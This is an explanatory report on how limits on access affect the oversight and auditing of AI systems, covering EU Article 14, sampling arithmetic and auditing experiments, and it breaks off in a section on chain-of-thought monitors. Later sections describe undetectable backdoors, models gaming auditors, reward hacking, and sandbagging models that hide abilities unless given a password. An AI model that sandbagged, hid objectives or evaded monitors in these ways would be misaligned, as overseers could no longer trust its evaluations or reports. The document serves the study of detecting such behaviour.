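# How limits on access to AI systems affect human oversight and review

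## What reviewers of AI systems need to see

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that people watch an AI system at work and can step in when something goes wrong. In a review, a person examines a system, or one action it proposes, and reaches a verdict. Both depend on evidence that the people doing the work rarely control. A developer chooses what an outside tester may query, and a software vendor chooses which of its product's actions to log.

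In early 2026, Syracuse University decided to keep Claude Cowork, an AI agent from Anthropic, disabled for everyone on campus. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an agent as an AI that can plan towards goals, carry out multi-step tasks and act on its environment "with little to no human oversight". Cowork can read, rewrite and permanently delete files in any folder that a user opens to it. According to the university's February 2026 notice, *Claude Cowork*, Anthropic's central logs did not cover the agent, and each conversation history was stored on the user's own computer. The university would therefore have had no central view of which files Cowork opened or what it did with them. It called the missing logs the "most critical concern", ahead of others including accidental deletions and the inability to enable the agent for only some departments.

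Anthropic has since closed much of the gap. According to Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code*, enterprise customers can now retrieve a transcript of each Cowork session, including prompts, responses and tool activity. The interface is still in beta for these sessions. Anthropic could resolve the objection about logs without changing the underlying model, because the objection concerned only what the university could read.

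### Oversight, review and the people who do them

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor an AI system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law requires it. "Deliberate" means an organisation has to give somebody the job and train them for it. Interventions range from correcting one output to retraining the system. Oversight succeeds to the extent that it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm.

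A review is narrower than oversight. The reviewer answers a particular question, such as whether a model is safe to release, and may have no power over what happens next.

Three kinds of reviewer matter most here. An outside evaluator tests a model independently of its developer, often before release. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that the companies building the most capable models increasingly rely on such tests to judge whether a model is safe to deploy. A security reviewer decides whether an organisation may use a system, as Syracuse did, and often has to reconstruct events when something goes wrong. The person who approves an agent's actions, usually its user, sees one request at a time and answers yes or no.

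Reviewers work at different speeds. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three types of oversight. In real-time oversight, a person checks individual outputs, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-written report on one patient. In systemic oversight, a developer watches for performance drift over many cases. Compliance oversight enforces regulations and contracts. A person who approves an agent's actions does real-time oversight, while a security reviewer mostly does compliance oversight. An outside evaluator is harder to classify, since the evaluator's work often ends before anyone uses the system and the developer keeps the power to intervene.

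### Conditions for effective oversight

An overseer needs more than the ability to see what a system is doing. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) starts from the idea that oversight exists to reduce risk, and argues that a person oversees effectively if and only if four conditions hold.

The person must have causal power, which means a real ability to change the system or its effects, and a stop button that does not work doesn't provide it. The person must also have epistemic access, or sufficient knowledge of the decision at hand: what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would do. The third condition is self-control, the ability to choose a course of action and follow it through, which exhaustion or tedious work can take away. Finally, the person needs fitting intentions, because an overseer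 of a university admissions system who wants to keep out applicants of colour could meet the other three conditions and use those abilities to do harm.

For Sterz and colleagues, epistemic access requires only enough knowledge to achieve the purpose of the oversight, and they name log files among the design features that help. They leave "enough" vague on purpose, because what counts as enough differs between, for example, a factory robot and an admissions tool. The conditions can therefore help diagnose what a particular reviewer lacks, but they cannot determine how many logs or which test results a given review needs. The argument is conceptual, and Sterz and colleagues leave how much each practical factor matters to later empirical research.

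Each of the three reviewers may meet some of these conditions but not others. Syracuse had causal power, through an organisation-wide switch, but very little epistemic access. An outside evaluator may know a model in detail but have no say over its release. A person approving an agent's actions can refuse any request that appears, but may know little beyond the request itself, and their attention can fade as requests pile up.

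Sterz and colleagues hold that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible for reducing a risk. On this view, an overseer who could not have known about a problem is not responsible for missing it, even if an organisation chart assigns it to that person. Gaube and colleagues similarly warn that badly designed oversight can give people responsibility without the agency to prevent harm, and so create an illusion of control.

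### What EU law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for "high-risk" systems, a category that includes certain uses in areas such as hiring and education as well as AI in some regulated products. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text as it stood on 27 July 2026. The provider, meaning the company that supplies the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The system must reach the deployer, the organisation that uses it, in a form that enables the people assigned to oversight to:

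- understand its capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, so that they can detect and address anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse what it produces
- intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe stop.

Each item applies only "as appropriate and proportionate", which leaves much to case-by-case judgement. A much firmer rule covers systems that identify people remotely by their biometric features. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with possible exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

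Sterz and colleagues analysed the text before its final adoption and found counterparts in it for most of their conditions. The powers to override and to stop correspond to causal power, and the duties about understanding and interpretation correspond to epistemic access. Fitting intentions have little direct equivalent. They also noticed that the list covers a system's output but not its input, which an overseer may need to know to judge the output. Article 14 also does not specify which records an overseer must be able to read; the Act deals with record-keeping in a separate article.

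None of this is binding yet. An annotated edition of *Article 14* gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. The article concerns people who oversee a system in use, so it gives little help to outside evaluators. The relevant European text for them is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which calls for "appropriate" access but, as Charnock and colleagues point out, does not explain what that means in practice.

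### Kinds of access

An access restriction is any limit on what a reviewer of an AI system may query, read, run, ask or publish. AI auditors mostly use the same terms for the main levels of access, though they draw the boundaries between them in different places.

With black-box access, the reviewer can send inputs to a system and see its outputs. An evaluator might ask a model several hundred questions about dangerous chemistry and grade the answers. White-box access also lets the reviewer examine or alter the model's internals, which include its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its activations (the values it computes while processing an input). An evaluator could then retrain the model on a small set of examples to find out whether it has a hidden harmful ability. Grey-box access gives a partial view of the internals, such as the probability the model assigned to each possible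 next word. These probabilities help an evaluator estimate how likely an answer is without repeated sampling.

Outside-the-box access is access to information about the system, such as its training data, source code, documents and internal test results, or to the staff who built it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also includes logs and organisational records, and treats this access as separate from the other levels, which are cumulative. A reviewer can therefore have extensive outside-the-box access without any of the other levels, or the reverse. Syracuse wanted Cowork's logs and had no use for its weights. Internal test reports can matter just as much to an outside evaluator. Charnock and colleagues mention developers who publish results only from tests with safeguards switched on, which makes a system look less dangerous than it would be if users got around the safeguards. Full reports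 would let an evaluator see that difference.

A model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before an answer or action, can help an evaluator tell a model that refuses a task from one that cannot do it. It is hard to classify as a type of access. It is model output, and Charnock and colleagues list it under black-box access, but a developer can hide it while still showing the answers. The classification of other items also varies. *Frontier AI Auditing* counts "helpful-only" models, which are versions without the training to refuse harmful requests, as outside-the-box access, while Charnock and colleagues count them as black-box access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) includes the training data in white-box access. A statement that an evaluator "had black-box access" is therefore hard to interpret without a list of what the evaluator could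 do.

*AI Forensics*, which covers investigations after an incident, defines levels of access by the material an investigator can obtain, regardless of the investigator's official role. Its typical white-box investigator is the company that owns the model, while its typical black-box investigator is an outside regulator or response team that needs the owner's cooperation to see more. An investigator with more legal authority may therefore have less access to the system.

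*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for any informative audit, because it yields concrete evidence of how the system under examination behaves in practice. It also carries less risk than deeper access. The paper leaves open when a reviewer needs more than this minimum.

Three further terms of access have nothing to do with the depth of the view.

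Reviewers need enough time to test a system. The EU code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues report that the external evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week. They write that evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests or repeat failed ones.

Reviewers also need contact with the developer's staff. A model can fail a test because it lacks an ability or because the evaluator set up a tool wrongly, and staff may be able to tell which. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers appoint a dedicated liaison to coordinate the work.

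An evaluator's right to publish affects everyone who relies on its work. Confidentiality agreements and redaction (removing information from a report before publication) can make a developer more willing to share sensitive material, but they can also keep readers of the report from learning something the evaluator knows.

### Limits on the agent and limits on the reviewer

Agents complicate this further because people restrict them too. A permission is a rule that lets an agent take an action, forbids the action, or makes the agent ask first. Anthropic calls these allow, deny and ask rules in Claude Code, its agent for programmers, which checks the deny rules first. A university limits the agent if it forbids it to open a folder of student records, but limits the reviewer if it bars its own security staff from reading the agent's logs.

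Permissions affect what there is for reviewers to see. An ask rule requires a request to a person before an action runs, while an allow rule lets the action run without one, so the person learns of it later or not at all. Anyone who wants to check afterwards needs an audit log, a record of who or what did which action, when, and with what result. According to Anthropic's *Making Claude Cowork ready for enterprise*, Cowork can report the files it reads or modifies and whether a person or an automatic setting approved each action. But Cowork sends none of this data until an administrator sets up a destination for it, according to Anthropic's *Monitor Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*. The evidence available to a security reviewer may therefore depend on whether someone configured this months before the review.

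Logs also differ in how much they contain. The export described in Anthropic's *Access audit logs* covers the past 180 days and identifies chats by code, without their titles or content. A reviewer with only that file could tell that a conversation took place but not what it was about, and would need a separate export to see the content.

A reviewer who checks only the central settings could misjudge which files an AI agent can read. The University of Vermont's *Claude Code permissions sandboxing* explains that users cannot override a deny rule that administrators manage. But they can widen what the agent's commands may read inside the sandbox, a boundary that the operating system enforces around those commands.

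Outside evaluators also need to know an agent's permissions and tools. Charnock and colleagues say a developer should disclose both even at the lowest level of disclosure, because the same model can perform quite differently depending on the software around it. An evaluator who tests an agent without its usual tools may be measuring a weaker system than the one the public will use.

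## How missing access lowers the chance of finding a problem

Reviewers miss problems mainly because the evidence is in material they cannot see, or because they see it but fail to recognise it. Simple arithmetic shows how each failure lowers the chance of finding a problem, and how much confidence to place in a review that finds nothing.

### Coverage and detection rate

Coverage is the share of a system's relevant activity that a reviewer can see. The detection rate is the probability that the reviewer notices a problem in the material they can see. If a problem is equally likely to occur anywhere in the activity, the chance of catching it is coverage times the detection rate.

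In an invented example, an AI agent carries out 1,000 tasks for a company and deletes the wrong file during one of them. The security reviewer has logs for 800 of the tasks, a coverage of 0.8. If those logs include the deletion, the reviewer has a 90% chance of noticing it. The overall chance of catching the mistake is therefore 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, or 72%.

A more careful reviewer could raise this to 80% at most, because nobody can notice a deletion in a missing log. More logs help only if the reviewer can still read them properly. If, again with invented numbers, the company supplies all 1,000 logs and the extra reading lowers the detection rate from 0.9 to 0.7, the chance of catching the mistake is 70%, slightly lower than before.

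The multiplication overstates the chance of finding a problem when problems are concentrated in the part reviewers can't see. For example, Syracuse University could have had a complete central record of its ordinary chats with Claude but no central record of a file that Cowork deleted.

### How many records a reviewer needs

Many problems recur, and a reviewer often reads only a sample of the records. Let r be the share of records that contain the problem, and n the number of records the reviewer draws at random. Each record drawn is free of the problem with probability 1 − r, so all n are free of it with probability (1 − r)^n. The chance that the sample contains at least one case is therefore 1 − (1 − r)^n.

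Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in 1 of every 1,000 conversations. A reviewer who reads 500 random transcripts has a 39% chance of seeing at least one case, and a reviewer who reads 3,000 has a 95% chance. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the number of tests a reviewer needs as ln(1/η)/r, where r is the rate at which the problem occurs and η is the chance of missing it that the reviewer will tolerate. For a 5% chance of missing it, this is about 3/r, so a problem that is ten times rarer requires ten times as many tests.

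The formula counts every case in the sample, including those the reviewer doesn't recognise. If the reviewer in this invented example recognises only half the cases, the effective rate falls to 1 in 2,000, and reading 3,000 transcripts gives a 78% chance of finding at least one.

Safety tests usually cover far fewer queries than a model receives once it is in use. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts typical test sets at hundreds to thousands of queries, while widely used models process billions a day. A hypothetical fault that occurs in one in a million queries would have a 0.3% chance of appearing at least once in 3,000 tests, but would appear about 1,000 times in a billion queries.

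Jones and colleagues tried to close this gap by measuring how likely each test prompt was to produce a harmful answer, even if the model's first answer was harmless. They then extrapolated from the riskiest prompts to a larger number of queries. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Most of these experiments used the model's word probabilities, so a reviewer with only black-box access might need costly repeated sampling instead. The method also assumes that the test prompts resemble the prompts people will actually send.

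In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI tested a new model by having it write the next reply in real conversations that users had held with an earlier model. They argue that, with a representative sample, coverage depends largely on how many conversations the evaluator samples and how sensitive the checks are. They set about 0.003% as the lowest rate of new misbehaviour they expected to detect. With random sampling, a reviewer would need about 100,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case at that rate.

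Even this sample excluded business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attachments and the coding agent Codex, so it offers little evidence about misbehaviour that occurs only in those settings. Outside evaluators do not normally have such logs, but Williams and colleagues found that a public collection of chats gave useful, though weaker, predictions.

The rate of a problem in testing can also differ from its rate in use. Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would engage in "calculator hacking", a way of exploiting its training rewards, in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2 per 100,000. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one.

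In the preprint, Srivastava calculates how large such errors can become in the worst case, using a model that behaves exactly like a safe one except under a condition that is rare in testing and common in use. An example is a self-driving car tested almost entirely in dry weather and then sold in a snowy region. If the condition occurs with probability ε in testing and δ in use, and raises the average harm by L on a scale from 0 to 1, then m random tests cannot guarantee an average error below (δL/4)(1 − ε)^m. With invented values of 1 in 10,000 for ε, one half for δ, 1 for L and 1,000 tests, this limit is about 0.11. The corresponding limit for evaluators who choose their own queries is far smaller, because that proof assumes the condition is as rare in use as in testing.

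### When the reviewed party chooses the sample

The sampling formula works only if the reviewer draws at random from all the relevant records. Suppose a company holds a million transcripts, of which 1,000 contain dangerous advice, and gives a reviewer 3,000 that it has already confirmed are harmless. The formula would give a 95% chance of finding at least one transcript with dangerous advice, but the true chance is zero.

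The chance of finding a problem is also zero if the company lets the reviewer sample freely from some records but withholds the ones that contain every case. The rate in the visible records is then zero, and 1 − (1 − 0)^n is zero for any number of records n that the reviewer reads. A company can cause this unintentionally if, for example, it withholds conversations with medical patients for privacy reasons and those conversations happen to contain all the dangerous medical advice.

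A reviewer may be unable to tell from a sample alone that something is wrong. *Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara, 2019) studies an organisation that publishes a sample of its decisions as evidence that it treats groups fairly. The paper shows, in theory and in experiments, that the organisation could select a misleading sample in a way that outsiders would find hard to detect.

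Something similar seems to have happened with Meta's Ad Library, a public database that Japanese regulators searched for scam advertisements. According to Reuters' *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026), internal documents describe how Meta staff identified the search terms that Japanese users relied on most to find scams. The staff repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted advertisements that looked fraudulent. One memo reported fewer than 100 such advertisements in a week and none on the last four days. Meta told Reuters that this was not misleading because it also removed the advertisements from its platforms. The deletions may well have protected some users, but they also made the regulators' searches an unreliable measure of how many scams remained under other search terms.

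### What a clean report is worth

A review that finds no serious flaw is evidence that there isn't one, and Bayes' rule gives the probability that one exists anyway. Let p be the probability of a serious flaw before the review, and s the share of such flaws that the review would find. If the review never raises a false alarm, the probability of a flaw after a clean report is p(1 − s) divided by p(1 − s) + (1 − p).

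In a hypothetical group of 1,000 AI systems, 100 have a serious flaw, so p is 10%. The table uses these numbers to illustrate the rule for three reviews.

| Share of flaws the review finds | Systems with a clean report | Flawed systems among them | Chance of a flaw after a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 920 | 20 | 2.2% |
| 30% | 970 | 70 | 7.2% |
| 0% | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |

A review that finds 80% of flaws cuts the risk by more than three quarters, while one that finds 30% cuts it by little more than a quarter, even though their clean reports may look the same. Limited access can easily account for this difference. If flaws are spread evenly, a reviewer who catches 90% of the flaws in the activity they can see, but sees only a third of the relevant activity, will find 30% of all flaws.

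False assurance is unjustified confidence in a clean review that could not have found the problem. In the invented example, a reader who believes the review finds 80% of flaws will estimate the remaining risk at 2.2%. If the review actually finds 30%, the risk is more than three times as high. If every flaw lies in the withheld part, a clean review should not change the reader's estimate of the risk.

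Readers therefore need to know what the reviewer could see. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) also argue, in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, that nobody can properly interpret an audit without knowing the auditor's access and methods. Even with that information, p and s are usually rough guesses, since no one has a complete list of the flaws that reviewers missed.

### Backdoors that queries cannot find

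A malicious developer could also hide a flaw so that no feasible number of queries would reveal it. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved this for classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories. In their main example, a bank hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company leaves a backdoor that lets anyone with a secret key get an application approved by making a tiny change to it.

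According to one theorem, a dishonest trainer can turn any classifier into a backdoored version that a reviewer without the secret key cannot tell from the original. Even if the reviewer can query both versions and compare the answers, they have no practical way to find a single input on which the two versions differ. The proof assumes that the reviewer has only black-box access and realistic limits on computing power, and that secure digital signatures exist, meaning signatures that nobody can feasibly forge without the key.

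Neither cleverly chosen queries nor a much larger budget helps here. The theorem shows that good results from black-box tests cannot by themselves rule out deliberate sabotage by whoever trained the model. It does not imply that backdoors of this kind are common, and it does not cover accidental flaws.

Even a reviewer with white-box access can miss a backdoor. For two specialised training methods, Goldwasser and colleagues constructed backdoors that remain undetectable even to a reviewer with the full model and its training data. Their proofs rest on further cryptographic assumptions, and they leave open whether the result extends to other popular methods. The trainer hides these backdoors by tampering with the random numbers used in training. A reviewer who oversees training could prevent this by supplying those numbers and verifying that the trainer used them correctly.

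A more recent result is more encouraging for reviewers with deep access. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of corrupted training examples, a common type in research on language models. Installing such a backdoor in effect teaches the model a rule for recognising the trigger. A defender with white-box access and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can repeat the process and learn the same rule. In Kaneko's experiments on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, no backdoor both worked for the attacker and resisted reconstruction.

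This does not contradict the earlier theorem, which concerns backdoors that enter a model by other routes. In practice, though, the defender needs examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, and Kaneko acknowledges that white-box access alone does not provide them. A reviewer who has never seen the backdoor triggered may have no reason to look for it.

### Systems that answer auditors differently

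A company that can recognise an auditor's questions can hide a flaw without using a backdoor. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer who knows the test cases can adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

Asking the system to explain itself does not solve the problem. *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compares an online service to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but gives each of them some other reason. A person at the door can check that the reason fits their own case, but not that the bouncer applies it to everyone. The paper proves that a single explanation from a remote service cannot rule out discrimination. Someone who collects several explanations might notice a contradiction, but the chance of finding one was low in tests with credit data.

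A company might also answer the auditor honestly and then replace the model. In *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) assumed that the new model must still give the same answers to the auditor's questions, since the auditor could ask them again. If the company's type of model is flexible enough to fit any set of answers, the auditor can't learn from those questions how the new model will answer others, and no method of choosing questions can do better than random sampling. In their experiments, more flexible models were harder to audit robustly, and they argue that regulators should have more than black-box access.

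*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) proposes making black-box audits harder to cheat by giving the auditor a private set of cases with known correct answers, such as posts that a moderation system should plainly allow. A company that alters its answers to look fair may then get too many of these cases wrong. This limits how much unfairness the company can hide, but only while the cases stay secret. If the company knows what the auditor expects, it can always choose answers that look both fair and honest.

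The secrecy matters because a company may need to change very few answers to hide a problem. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of 400 people in two equal groups, which compares how often each group receives a favourable decision. Each changed answer moves one group's rate by 1/200, or 0.005, so two changes can hide a gap of 0.01. The auditor can include check questions with known answers and see whether the company has altered any of those answers. By the same sampling formula, 50 check questions that the company cannot recognise would give the auditor about a 22% chance of catching at least one of the two changes.

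One proposed remedy is to hide from the company which of its answers the auditor reads. The company answers a larger set of questions, and a cryptographic technique lets the auditor read a random selection of the answers in secret. To be confident of passing, the company must then falsify answers across the whole set, which makes it more likely to alter its answer to a check question. In simulations, this often roughly doubled the chance of detection. But in a dataset where the smaller group made up only about 8% of the cases, the chance remained very small even with 50 check questions.

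The auditor learns no more about the model than in an ordinary black-box audit, so a company has less reason to object on grounds of secrecy. However, the method needs a regulator with the power to impose it. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues tested it only on systems that make yes-or-no decisions, so its value for audits of chatbots or agents is less certain.

### When less information helps a reviewer

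More information can hurt a review only when the reviewer gives some fact the wrong weight, which people sometimes do. A reviewer who learns that a respected developer has already declared a model safe may read the transcripts less carefully, and one who knows which company built a model may judge its answers more or less harshly as a result.

Blind review withholds such information until the reviewer has reached a verdict. This can raise the detection rate without reducing coverage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reviewer sees every relevant transcript and notices 90% of problems, but only 60% after hearing the developer's conclusion. If the transcripts contain all the evidence, withholding the conclusion would raise the chance of catching a problem from 60% to 90%.

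The same reasoning does not justify withholding the transcripts. Blinding helps when the hidden fact would bias the reviewer more than inform them, and a company with an interest in the outcome will find that hard to judge. It is safer for the reviewer, or someone independent of the company, to decide what to hide. The reviewer can then record a first verdict, see what was hidden, and explain any change of mind.

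Williams and colleagues used a form of blinding in their forecasts for GPT-5.4 by fixing their predictions before they looked at the rates of misbehaviour after release. The predictions did, however, include a change to the method made after the release date. They did not measure how much the blinding improved their judgement. They had also registered their hypotheses and scoring rules in advance, and one hypothesis failed because the forecasts were, overall, no more accurate than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. If they had chosen the scoring rules after seeing the results, they could have picked ones that made the forecasts look better.

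## What experiments show about access to models and their reasoning

Researchers can plant flaws in AI models to measure what share of them reviewers find. In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a hidden flaw, and another group tries to discover it. The organisers know what the flaw is, so they can see how well reviewers do with different kinds of access.

These games test the widely held view that reviewers who can examine and retrain a model will find dormant abilities and rare failures that queries miss, as Casper and colleagues argued in 2024. Charnock and colleagues also expect wider access to reduce false alarms. So far, the experiments support these claims for some problems but not others.

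### Four teams and a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to pursue high scores from its reward system, whether or not it did what the rewards were meant to encourage, and to conceal this aim. Four human teams then investigated the model, and three found the objective, according to Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues in *AuditBench* (2026).

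People can therefore uncover an aim that a model has learned to hide, but four teams are too few to show which kind of access made the difference. If one team had narrower access than the others and only one team failed, it would be that team a quarter of the time even if access had no effect. An experiment with eight teams, four of them randomly assigned black-box access, could provide stronger evidence. If access had no effect and four teams failed, they would be the four with black-box access only 1 time in 70.

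Assigning access at random also matters because teams differ in skill. If the most experienced researchers receive the model's weights, nobody can tell whether they succeeded because of the weights or their experience. Sheshadri and colleagues also point out that a team cannot repeat the game once it knows the answer.

### Models that hide what they can do

A model is sandbagging when it conceals its abilities, for example by failing a test of dangerous skills that it could pass. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and its partners tested whether reviewers could detect sandbagging. A "red team" of three or four people prepared five models. Two of them (Cedar and Oak) performed below their ability on some tests unless the input contained a secret password. The other three did not sandbag, but the red team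 gave two of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to attract suspicion.

A "blue team" of similar size had to identify the sandbaggers. It had the weights of all five models from the start. In the first phase, over 160 person-hours, it could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, which are simple classifiers that look for signs of deception in a model's activations. It could not retrain the models.

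The blue team judged only one of the five models correctly. It caught Oak but cleared Cedar, which was also sandbagging, and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". It put the probability of sandbagging above 90% for each innocent model. The red team had trained Cedar to imitate a real, weaker model, so its wrong answers looked like genuine mistakes. Yew, one of the innocent models, was a copy of the trusted model that the blue team was using for comparison, with added layers that did nothing. Because Yew looked larger, the blue team expected it to perform better and mistook its ordinary failures for sandbagging.

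The probes had given Cedar high deception scores across many tests, and no other model showed such a consistent pattern. But the probes also reacted to the double negatives, and the blue team did not trust them enough to rely on this white-box evidence against Cedar.

In the second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and permission to retrain the models. It trained a model suspected of sandbagging on a single correct answer from a stronger model, then measured how much the suspected model's test score rose. One example should teach a weak model very little, so a large rise suggests that the model already had the ability. Cedar's scores rose sharply on several tests, and the team raised its estimate of the probability that Cedar was sandbagging from 25% to 96%.

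The team still classified only two of the five models correctly. It lowered its estimated probability of sandbagging to 49% for both Oak and the innocent model Maple, which corrected its mistake about Maple but made it wrong about Oak. The team ran out of time to retrain Oak on hacking challenges, the only tests where Oak sandbagged, and it never retrained Yew. A later analysis found that retraining on one example would have raised Oak's score on those challenges by about 35 percentage points. Taylor and colleagues believe this would have persuaded the team that Oak was sandbagging. But more time would not have removed every false alarm, because the same method raised an innocent model's score on a science test by 10 points.

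This design cannot separate the value of retraining from the value of 80 extra hours with the same models. The organisers also chose the tools for the second phase after seeing the results of the first, although they did not tell the blue team those results. The study had one blue team and ten models, five of them from a practice game, and Taylor and colleagues do not claim to have measured a general detection rate.

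The practice game suggests that black-box methods can work against cruder concealment. The red team had made only a minimal effort to hide its two sandbagging models. Using only transcripts and prompts, the blue team identified one of them in 40 person-hours, with no false positives.

### An audit repeated thousands of times

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human reviewers with an AI agent, which can start each audit with no memory of the last. They trained 56 versions of one language model, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as constant flattery or a quiet preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. Half the models learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from documents that described it. The researchers then trained all the models not to confess. The tougher version of this training penalised confessions as well as rewarding answers that revealed nothing.

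The investigator, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the target. Sheshadri and colleagues gave it one extra tool at a time and let it write 25,000 tokens (words or parts of words) before it made ten guesses. An audit succeeded if any guess matched the hidden behaviour. They ran 16 audits for each model in each of 13 set-ups, more than 11,000 in total.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access it needs | Audits that succeeded |
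|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a second model writing the prompts | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Sampling of user messages, with a second model writing the prompts | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a second model writing the prompts | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Any of these three, with the investigator writing the prompts | Black-box | 34.5–35.0% |
| Honesty steering | White-box | 22.3% |

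In text completion, the target continues raw text outside the usual chat format. In user-message sampling, it writes what a user might say next, and in prefilling, it has to begin its reply with words the investigator chose. These tools require control over the raw text the model receives, but not a view of its internals. A reviewer with only a chat window may also have "black-box access", but that reviewer's results would be closer to the 35.5% in the first row.

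White-box tools helped most with the models that were easiest to audit, which had learned from documents and received the milder training against confession. For these models, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. For models with the tougher training, investigators with white-box tools did slightly worse on average than those with chat alone.

Even where a white-box tool helped, a black-box tool sometimes did better. One model argued against proposed AI regulations, and the investigator discovered this in 1 of 16 audits by chat alone. It succeeded in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into features that people can label, and in 15 with prefilling or text completion and a second model writing the prompts. None of the white-box tools helped the investigator find another behaviour, giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. When the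 investigator had two models with this behaviour write user messages, the models invented users who worked at Anthropic. With this clue, the investigator succeeded in 15 of 16 audits of one model and 14 of 16 of the other.

The investigator often had useful evidence and failed to use it. The sparse autoencoder showed that one model was representing the input and output formats of programming contests. This was a strong clue, because the model cheated on coding tests, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles. Honesty steering, which alters a model's activations to push it towards honest answers, often led models to admit to faults they did not have, and the investigator wasted effort on them. In both cases, the additional material did not raise the detection rate and sometimes lowered it.

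Summaries of earlier test conversations had a similar effect. Investigators that read them questioned the target about a third as often as those that did not, and their overall success rate was 30.9%.

These results may reflect the abilities of Claude Haiku 4.5 as much as the value of white-box access. A human specialist might interpret the same features better, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap to narrow as agents improve. The experiment also provides little evidence about false alarms, because an investigator could make ten guesses with no penalty for wrong ones. For the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and received the tougher training, the average success rate was 22.2%. No tool improved on ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points.

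### Planted biases in medical answers

White-box tools can also be more useful for some problems than for others, even when little else changes. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, trained a small language model to show one of three biases when answering medical questions: favouring a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis for women, aggressive treatment for young patients, or low doses for Asian patients. They trained it only on which answer to choose, so that its written reasoning would stay close to the original model's.

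An AI auditor examined 163 model versions. It saw ten biased answers from each, then had 15 turns to investigate, and each use of a white-box tool took two of those turns. All three white-box tools helped it identify the racial bias. It was less successful at identifying the age bias with honesty steering than with conversation alone.

Auditing through conversation worked best when a model's chain of thought openly used the patient's sex, age or race to reach the answer. The correlation between how often a model did this and how well the auditor performed with black-box access was 0.79. Some of this correlation may reflect differences between the three biases, since race was the easiest to detect overall and age the hardest. But it suggests that reviewers need less access to a model's internals when the model states its reason in writing.

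Wang and colleagues also found that how a fault is planted in a model can distort the comparison between tools. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, a model had learned to answer only "yes" or "no" when deciding whether to buy a car. When an auditor asked it to explain a decision, it gave no reason. Black-box questioning looked weak partly because the training had damaged the model's ability to hold a conversation. Wang and colleagues recommend checking for such damage before drawing conclusions about a tool.

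### Monitors with and without the chain of thought

A monitor is a person or a second AI model that watches an AI system's activity and flags problems. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that when a harmful action requires reasoning, a monitor needs the incriminating part to appear in the chain of thought in a form it can read. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) points out that the monitor must also be able to use this reasoning to detect dangerous behaviour.

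In *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), Guan and colleagues introduced tests that measure how much seeing a model's reasoning helps a monitor. The model performs a task, and the monitor answers a question about what the model did. In one type of test, the monitor must judge whether a hint added to the task changed the model's answer. In another, it must work out which steps the model took to solve a mathematical problem. A third type asks about a property of the result, such as whether a programming agent cheated. The monitor may see only the chain of thought, only the actions and final answer, or all of these.

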